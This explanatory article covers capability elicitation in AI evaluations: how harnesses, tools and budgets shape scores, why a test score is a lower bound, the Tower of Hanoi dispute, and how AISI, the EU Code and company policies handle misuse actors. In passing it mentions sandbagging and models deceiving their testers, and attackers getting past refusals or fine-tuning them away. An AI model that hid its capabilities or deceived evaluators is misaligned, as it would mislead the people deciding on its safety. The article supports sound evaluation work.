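# Capability elicitation through richer inputs, outputs and tools

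## What a capability score measures

Capability elicitation is the effort to get an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers may rewrite the instructions, connect the model to other software, or let it run for longer and try again. Developers and governments use test results to decide whether a model is safe to train further, release or keep, so a test that brings out only part of what a model can do may make a dangerous model look harmless. The hidden part can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same puzzle games, with two versions of the software that connected the model to the games.

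### One task, step by step

A language model is a neural network that takes in a list of tokens and produces a number for every possible next token. Tokens are short words or pieces of words, and software splits text into them before the network receives it. Other software picks a token according to the network's numbers, adds it to the list and runs the network again, so a reply grows one token at a time. The maximum length of the list is called the context window, and it limits how much text and other input the model can attend to at once. The model itself is only the trained network, with its weights (the numbers learned in training) held fixed.

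A language model only produces tokens. To repair a computer program, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that controls what the model sees, which actions it can take and what carries over from step to step. A tool is a function the model can call through the harness, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a debugger. An agent is a model and a harness working together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both.

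In a task like one Anthropic uses as an illustration, an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The harness first assembles a context containing the task description, some standing instructions, and a list of three tools that read a file, edit a file and run the tests. This context is the first observation. The model produces some reasoning tokens, which say that the fault is probably in the code that checks passwords, and then a few tokens in an agreed format that request a particular file. That request is the action. The harness, rather than the model, then recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the context for the next step.

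With the code in its context, the model generates reasoning that the check skips empty passwords, then calls tools to edit the code and run the tests. The harness runs the tests and returns the results, which show that the test for an empty password passes but the test for a missing password still fails. After a second edit and test run, both tests pass, the model writes a closing message, and the loop ends.

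A grader (scoring logic) then judges the attempt. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the login task, the outcome is whether the repaired code rejects empty passwords. Each attempt is called a trial, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run.

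*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in terms of control theory. The agent's whole state at step t, including any stored memory, is sₜ. The harness applies a function c to select the part of the state that the model will see. The model produces an action aₜ, drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on c(sₜ). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness combines sₜ, aₜ and oₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. Nothing from one step reaches the model at the next unless the harness puts it there. If the harness in the login task had discarded the test output, the model could not have found out that its first edit fell short.

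Information passes through this loop along four channels:

- what the model receives, such as the task description and the contents of the file;
- what it can do, which in the login task is to read, edit and run tests;
- what it keeps between steps, such as its earlier reasoning and the record of its edits;
- what feedback it gets on its own actions, such as the name of the test that failed.

The first and last items overlap because feedback also reaches the model as text. They are still worth separating, because a harness might show the model every file in the project but never show it whether an edit worked.

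"Bandwidth" has an exact meaning in engineering, but people use it loosely for language models, to cover the quantity of information, its form and the number of exchanges. A ten-thousand-line test log and a single line naming the failed test may both contain the fact that matters, but the single line may well be more useful to the model. Likewise, an agent allowed to run the tests after every edit is better placed than one allowed to run them only once, even if each run returns the same amount of text.

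### A score belongs to a model, a harness and a budget

Model M, run under harness h with budget b, gets a score S(M, h, b) on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grader. The score can be the share of tasks solved, averaged over many trials. The inference budget, or budget for short, limits the tokens, time, money or attempts the model may use.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar expression, B(M, H), with no separate term for the budget. The budget should have its own term because, as AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports, raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast frontier AI appears to advance.

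Published results normally specify M but often give little detail about h or b. Zhang and colleagues collect cases that show how much this omission can matter. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models under the standardised harness. This is a position paper and its examples were chosen to support its argument, but this one is hard to dismiss.

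A harness can also do so much that the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setting in which the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in templates. Average scores are highest in this setting, and different models tie. The paper concludes that a score quoted without its level of scaffolding "is not interpretable". That is right for comparisons between models but a little too strong for a single model, since the score still shows that the model performed at least that well in some harness.

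Tool access is one of several elicitation methods. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or the internet, agent scaffolds, generating several answers and having the evaluator take the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. In the notation above, prompts, tools and scaffolds all change h. Repeated sampling mostly changes b. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but this only helps if something can pick out the attempt that worked. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, changes the weights and so replaces M with a different model. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance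 by as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Nobody can try every harness. An evaluator can, however, state which ones count. Let H be a set of harnesses and B a set of budgets. The elicited capability of model M, relative to those sets, is

E(M; H, B) = max S(M, h, b), taken over every h in H and every b in B.

This maximum is the best score that any listed harness obtains with any listed budget. A test's elicitation gap is that maximum minus the score the test measured.

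If we add harnesses to H to make a larger set H′, the maximum score cannot fall, because H′ still contains the harness that produced it. The maximum rises if one of the new harnesses does better, and otherwise stays the same. The same holds for adding budgets to B. A test covers a limited collection of harnesses and budgets, and the people who later use or misuse the model may have others, so the best score from a test is a lower bound on what the model can reach with a wider collection.

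This is a statement about the maximum over a set, and it does not mean that giving a model more tools always helps. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific simulation, access to the simulator raised five models' scores by between 15 and 41.5 percentage points. A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 40.5% without the tool, when prompted to reason step by step, and 23.5% with it. It used up its permitted steps navigating the interface and often gave no answer. A second tool interface, without that overhead, raised its score to 47.0%. Under the definition, the model's elicited capability is 40.5% if the set contains only the harness without the tool. Adding the first tool interface leaves it at 40.5%, because the evaluator can still use the original harness. Adding the second raises it to 47.0%.

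A tool can lower a score even when the model does not call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject area that could not supply the answer. A question about the capital of Australia, for example, came with a function for looking up data about places. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. The guarantee therefore holds only if an evaluator keeps both the plain harness and the one with more tools, and reports the better result. Replacing one with the other does not enlarge H.

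The argument concerns true average scores, but an evaluator has only estimates from a limited number of trials. If someone tries twenty harnesses on fifty tasks and reports the highest result, that result will partly reflect luck and may exceed the true maximum. Evaluators usually correct for this by running the winning harness again on fresh tasks. The bound also assumes a sound test, since a model that has memorised the answers can score well without the ability being tested.

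Several organisations already treat their own results as lower bounds. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, considers its published figures reasonable lower bounds. In its safety framework, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes its results as lower bounds, since it used a single harness and a deliberately simple method of using its inference budget.

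A capability score is a lower bound, which may be close to the model's true capability or far below it. To measure how much the harness affects a score, Starace ran five models under three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The simplest harness was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The other two were more structured. Both added a separate planning stage, and one also had a role that reviewed progress. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the ReAct harness had a web browser while the other two had a search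 tool and a text editor. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their harness.

How far a score falls below a model's actual ability can also differ between models in the same study. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and put less effort into the rest. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ considerably in how much ability the study missed.

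### What a low score can mean

When a model fails nearly every task in a test, the test itself may be at fault. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many trials, the task is usually broken. A reference solution that passes the grader shows that the task can be done. In that case, the low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that its inputs, outputs or tools prevent it from showing the ability, or that it is withholding the ability.

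*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes abilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or similar steering can bring out, from abilities that are absent, which the model would need training to acquire. Absence is harder to establish, though most people assume it first. A single success under a new harness refutes it, and however many times a model fails, it might still succeed under a harness nobody has tried.

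OpenAI encountered the second possibility when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra later did so well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that its staff first wondered whether two-dimensional puzzles were unusually hard for their models. They then changed two settings in the harness, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but the increase is evidence that the harness had blocked some of the model's ability. The increase doesn't show why the model still failed other games. It may have lacked the ability to solve those, so two of the three readings can be true of the same score.

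Withholding covers refusals that result from a model's safety training. It also covers sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities.

Some failures are hard to classify as either a blocked channel or a withheld answer. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, Flash-Lite could name the anemometer as the answer to a question when it had no tool. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A line in the harness triggered this apparent refusal, and adding one sentence of instruction about the tool's scope brought the model's correct answers back up from 23.4% to 64.4%. Evaluators can reasonably count this as a fault in the channel, since a change to the harness repaired much of it and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was withholding answers.

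## Why a narrow channel hides an ability

A harness can hide a model's ability in at least five ways. It may fail to give the model a fact it needs, room to write the answer, space to work out the intermediate steps, or any sign that it has made a mistake. The interface may also be unlike anything in the model's training. These problems need different fixes, and nearly all of them arise in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers argued about for much of 2025.

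### Information that never arrives

Processing a message cannot add information about where the message came from. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Let X be the situation that a task concerns, Z what the harness shows the model, and A the model's answer. If A depends on X only through Z, then

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning may get more out of Z, but neither can raise the right-hand side.

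Liu (2026) proves a version of this for language-model systems in the unreviewed preprint *LLM Capability Limits*. If two equally common situations look identical through the interface but call for opposite answers, the model has to treat them the same way, so it is right at most half the time. In Liu's example, the correct answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, but the interface shows only the first bit. No amount of reasoning about that bit does better than guessing, while an interface that shows both bits makes a perfect score possible. An agent repairing a login system would be in the same position if the fault depended on a configuration file it couldn't open through its harness.

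The model's weights already hold a great deal of general knowledge, so the harness only has to supply what is particular to the case. The inequality concerns how much information reaches the model, not how easily the model can use it, so a short test report may still help more than a long log. Liu therefore distinguishes retrieval that filters text the system could already see from retrieval that adds a new fact. Only the second changes the best result that later reasoning could reach.

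### Answers that do not fit

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and fifteen disks take 32,767. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write. The full list for fifteen disks would then take some 330,000 tokens, about five times what DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, could write in one reply.

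A program that prints the same list takes a few lines, because it only needs the three-part rule, applied recursively. If the harness accepts and runs programs, the length of the list no longer matters.

Long answers are also more likely to contain a mistake, even when they fit easily. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. At 99.99% per move, a full list of the 32,767 moves for 15 disks is right about 4% of the time (0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷). *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calculates about 44% for 13 disks, which need 8,191 moves. On a chart of success against number of disks, the fall from 44% to 4% looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same.

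### Room for intermediate steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that run a fixed stack of layers once for every token they produce. Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before producing the next token, however hard the question. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it on the next run and continue from there. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

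*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer's depth bounds the number of serial computations it can perform without intermediate tokens, and that T intermediate tokens raise this bound to T. If T can grow polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ), then for every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve, there is a transformer that can solve it. This class of problems, P/poly, includes every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

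Transformers are much weaker without a chain of thought than with one. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without one inside TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the usual proof, the transformer writes the machine's state and tape contents as tokens, then carries out the machine's steps one by one.

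These theorems assume that the network's depth and numerical precision are fixed, and showing that the extra power is real requires some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, transformers still cannot solve problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network. For an evaluator, the most important limitation is that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, so a particular trained model may not have them.

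The fixed limit also applies only to models that must write text to keep computing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews work on looped transformers, which run their layers repeatedly and so gain serial steps without producing text. Forbidding written reasoning would hide less of such a model's ability.

*Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models that had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 scored 99% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on one of its puzzle benchmarks, but both scored 0% on another. The 0% scores are a poor guide to what either model could do with a chain of thought, though they don't prove that one would help.

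Writing out reasoning before answering sometimes makes a model perform worse. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three open Qwen models on picking suitable tools from a large collection, with their built-in thinking mode on or off. Turning it on lowered all three models' overall F1, a score that penalises both missed tools and wrong ones. The largest drop was from 0.461 to 0.268. Choosing from a collection may not need many serial steps, and the paper suggests that the extra reasoning drew the search away from the functions the task required.

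A code interpreter helps with both length and serial computation. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that, for any fixed token budget, some strategies fit when a tool does the computing or holds the memory, but exceed the budget when written out as text if the problem is large enough.

### Feedback and compounding errors

Consider a task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If errors go unnoticed, the model completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Now suppose the harness reveals every failure and lets the model try that step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, and the model completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

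That calculation assumes perfect detection, independent attempts and failures that do no lasting damage. If the harness catches only half the failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the whole task succeeds about 32% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake on every retry, feedback doesn't help. A step that locks an account or deletes a file may not allow a second attempt.

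*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied error correction to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The harness divided the task for the model, making each move a separate subtask. It sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable. The system completed every move without an error. Because the correction relied on agreement among the model's own answers, the method would fail on any step where the most common answer is wrong.

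This only works if the model uses the feedback. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models consistently relied more on their own internal simulations than on signals from the environment. Reasoning that accumulates in the context can crowd out or distort what the environment has returned.

### Unfamiliar interfaces

A model learns from text in particular formats. In a new format, it may be unlikely to produce the right action even when the context contains every fact it needs and leaves ample room for the answer. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes adding tools to a model that already reasons well in text as "not straightforward", because it requires reshaping a largely fixed policy. A policy is the model's learned tendency to choose one output over another in a given situation. A model trained to calculate in writing may well keep doing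 so when it has an interpreter.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse with its first simulator interface than without one, perhaps partly because the interface was unfamiliar, although its overhead may explain as much of the difference. Evaluators can make an interface more familiar by putting instructions and worked examples in the context, which doesn't change the model as further training would.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

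*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) compared "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The study used four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap places; River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is present; and Blocks World, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. The researchers took 25 samples for each puzzle and size, and a simulator checked every move.

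On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models led on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

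Lawsen replied within days. The most damaging point was that the study had marked the models down for not solving impossible versions of River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three.

Lawsen's other objection, about output limits, has held up less well. In the first version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. With this corrected, about 12 disks fit into 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before that. In the revised comment, Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model stopped to avoid making the list too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves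 the puzzle with 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing puzzles with and without Python. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When o4-mini could use Python on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, it simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a flawed plan and did not notice the flaw. These are individual cases, but they show that success can depend heavily on whether a model uses a tool to check its work.

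In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. The models had mostly failed at River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A limit on answer length can hardly explain a mistake that early.

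Compounding errors can explain the collapse. A model that errs once in 40 moves would complete a list of 255 moves only about 0.2% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and the collapse remained. This counts against sampling as the cause, but a model can still make occasional mistakes without randomness. A stronger objection is that the calculation assumes a constant error rate, which doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. It got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

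*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the compounding explanation more directly. It kept the number of disks at 10, varied how many moves the model had to write, shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the model an explicit algorithm. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the cause is not a failure of reasoning, though a good fit to one curve cannot rule out every other cause.

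In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same Tower of Hanoi puzzle but asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This set-up removed the pressure on output length, but errors could still compound because nothing corrected a wrong move. On River Crossing, puzzle size was a poor measure of difficulty. In tests limited to solvable puzzles, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three.

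Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool for making moves. The environment blocked illegal moves and showed the new position each time. Both models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. This counts against the idea that feedback solves the problem, but the study covers one puzzle with a single run per condition, and writing the whole solution at once may have let the models draw on memorised answers. The feedback was also limited, because it identified illegal moves but not legal moves that led nowhere.

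The long history of moves in the context may also have hurt performance. In one method compared in *LEAD* (2026), the model sees only the current position and produces one move, which prevents earlier mistakes in the context from causing new ones.

The clearest gains came from running code. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen 3 five times on each puzzle. Without tools, all four models failed every attempt at the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. With Python, they succeeded every time, even with 13 disks, the most tested. A scratchpad for carrying notes from one reply to the next made no difference at nine disks, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's successes from zero to four out of five on a Blocks World puzzle with nine blocks.

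Two of their other results are hard to interpret. No model solved Checker Jumping, with or without Python, although a short search program can solve the smallest version they tested. The prompt or the grading may partly explain these failures. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing with seven or more pairs under Apple's settings. No solution exists for those puzzles, so the reported successes should not count as evidence.

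Newer models show the same pattern on a different task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two frontier models problems based on circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, one model solved all ten problems at depth 15 and the other solved six. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100. With a code tool, accuracy on the deep problems rose from 1% to 88%, even with unfinished runs counted as failures.

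The exchange showed that some of the original River Crossing puzzles were impossible, that output limits do not explain the Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks, and that models which could not carry out the Tower of Hanoi procedure reliably in text could write a program that did. It left open whether carrying out a long procedure by hand is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools on purpose, because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and they compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Excluding tools is a reasonable way to study what a model does unaided, but someone who wants to use the model to cause harm can give it an interpreter.

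## Choosing which tools and users the test must assume

Whether a test should give the model an interpreter or any other tool depends on what the evaluator wants the result to show. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, makes this the first decision in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance because it shapes every later one. The guidance mainly concerns automatically graded questions, but the point applies at least as much to agents.

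### Comparing models, ruling a danger in and ruling it out

To claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator should run both through a common interface with the same budget, comparing S(M₁, h, b) with S(M₂, h, b). Otherwise a difference between harnesses can be mistaken for a difference between models. The Network advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to compare models at their best. A poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. In that case, the evaluator should put equal effort into tuning each model.

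To confirm a danger, an evaluator needs only one success, by any method, because it proves that the model can do the harmful thing with at least one harness and budget. A success after a thousand attempts still counts, though it matters how much those attempts cost and whether a real attacker could fail 999 times without getting caught.

The task also has to be close to the harm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for new tests on which a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It noted that Cybench, a set of security exercises, measures only a precursor of the most dangerous hacking abilities and doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws in software.

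Ruling a danger out is much harder, because the claim has to hold for every interface that a relevant user could build during the period it covers. For a user u, let Hᵤ be the harnesses that the user could build or obtain in that period, Bᵤ the budgets they could afford, and Mᵤ the models they could run. Mᵤ contains only the original model if the user cannot change its weights, and many fine-tuned versions if they can. If τ is the score at which the model would count as dangerous, the claim is that

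max S(M′, h, b) < τ, taken over every M′ in Mᵤ, h in Hᵤ and b in Bᵤ.

Nobody can test all of these combinations, so the evaluator tries to find the best one. METR (2024), for instance, recommends using the best available scaffolding and tools. If the claim covers the next year, Hᵤ also includes harnesses that people will build during that year, which evaluators can't test yet.

### Three users of one model

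AISI distinguishes malicious users by their skill at elicitation, their access to computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's network would need a different test for each of three possible users.

| | Novice with a chat product | Skilled team with programming access | State with the weights |
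|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Those in the product, such as web search or a code interpreter | A custom harness with debuggers, network scanners and a practice copy of the target | Anything, including tools that are not public |
| Budget | The message limit of a subscription | Many long attempts in parallel, limited by money and the provider's rate limits | Its own data centres |
| Weights | No access | No access, though some providers sell limited fine-tuning | Full access, so it can retrain the model and remove refusals |

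Suppose the developer treats a score of 20% as dangerous, and the best scores found on the same hundred tasks are 4% for the novice, 30% for the team and 45% for the state. The test has then shown that the danger is present for the team and the state. The 4% is some evidence that it is absent for the novice, but only if the testers searched hard enough among the things a novice could do. A report that gave only the 4% would be accurate but badly misleading, because it would omit the danger found for the other two users.

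The natural test for a novice uses the product as sold, with its safeguards on. The novice's lack of knowledge matters as much as their lack of tools, because they may be unable to tell which of the model's attempts works. They could try each one on the real target, but they would risk alerting its owner. Lack of skill limits them less reliably, because they can download a harness that an expert has published. Anyone who pays for API access can then run it, so a claim about chat users doesn't cover what the same people could do with a different account.

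To test what a skilled team could do with a model, evaluators need engineers who build and tune a harness as the team would. Evaluators also shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that the model can't do a task, because a team with enough time may find a way around the refusal. They can avoid this mistake by measuring a version of the model with few or no safeguards, then testing separately how well the safeguards hold.

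Access to the weights changes the claim most. The state can fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks, so the evaluator has to do some fine-tuning too. The state also faces no rate limit or monitoring, and the developer can't take the model back. If the developer has released the weights openly, other people can publish fine-tuned versions, and even the novice may get one. The claim then has no natural end date, so it would have to hold against tools that don't exist yet.

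### What AISI and the international network advise

AISI wrote its elicitation protocol as a checklist for its own teams. The teams begin by setting a baseline, choosing a type of analysis and running a pilot study. They then look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and work through the prompting techniques that could raise its score. They record what failed as well as what worked, so colleagues don't repeat experiments.

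No one outside the institute has to follow the protocol, and AISI describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still evolving. In its summary, AISI explains how attackers differ but does not specify which attacker a given test should assume. It considers tools that appear after release only in terms of forecasting. AISI thinks the gains from elicitation today may indicate what future models will be able to do, and calls this an area of continuing interest.

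The Network adopts one precaution from AISI's protocol and gives rough numbers for it. Evaluators use two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, and they don't look at the last group until tuning is over. A hundred tasks could be split into 4, 72 and 24. The split guards against choosing a harness that scored well by luck, but a small final group makes the score coarse, since each of 24 tasks is worth about four percentage points.

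The Network's guidance is also voluntary. Evaluators following it need to elicit a model's ability only to the level that the test's purpose requires, which may be below the model's upper limit.

### What the European code requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with these legal duties without following the Code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

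A developer that signs the Code accepts fairly specific duties on elicitation. Its methods must be at least state of the art, and must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The examples given include adapting computing time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Two minimum requirements fix the user and the interface:

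- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario.
- They must match the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolding or tools. This covers products that the developer plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models if it cannot exclude a similar use of its own.

The second requirement covers more than the launch product, so a developer considering a coding agent with a command line can't test the model only in a chat window. The Code also calls for enough computing and engineering support for testers to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

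The Code is vaguest about who the misuse actors are. Developers write their own risk scenarios, so they largely choose the actors. The Code is more exact in its rules on protecting weights from theft, where it defines an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. A developer could use the same description for the skilled team in the example above, though nothing requires it to. "State of the art" is also loosely defined. The glossary says only that it is the forefront of research, governance and technology and goes beyond best practice.

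The Code deals with tools that appear after an assessment in two ways. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for later improvements in capability. The Code doesn't specify how large this margin should be. Developers must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because the model has gained additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If someone else publishes a harness, that could also require an update, but only after the developer becomes aware of it.

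### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, comes close to specifying which users a test should assume. One threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team, which a footnote describes as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. For models that could automate research in key fields, the users include teams backed by leading states. In all three cases, the policy recommends that developers argue that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely.

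These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. Its plans for its own models are firmer, but it makes no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. It also says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds set no time limit. A model's weights stay useful to a thief for years, so an argument that covers theft should also cover tools that appear later.

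Evaluations can fall short of such policies in simple ways. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting for a chain of thought (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

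OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, likewise the company's own policy, states that a one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability. This allows for tools that arrive later but doesn't settle how large the allowance should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, describes a plan to run cheap, scalable evaluations often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. This division makes sense if the cheap tests are set to trigger a warning early, because weak elicitation then matters less.

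OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices, still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, fit the European Code and California's law on frontier AI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

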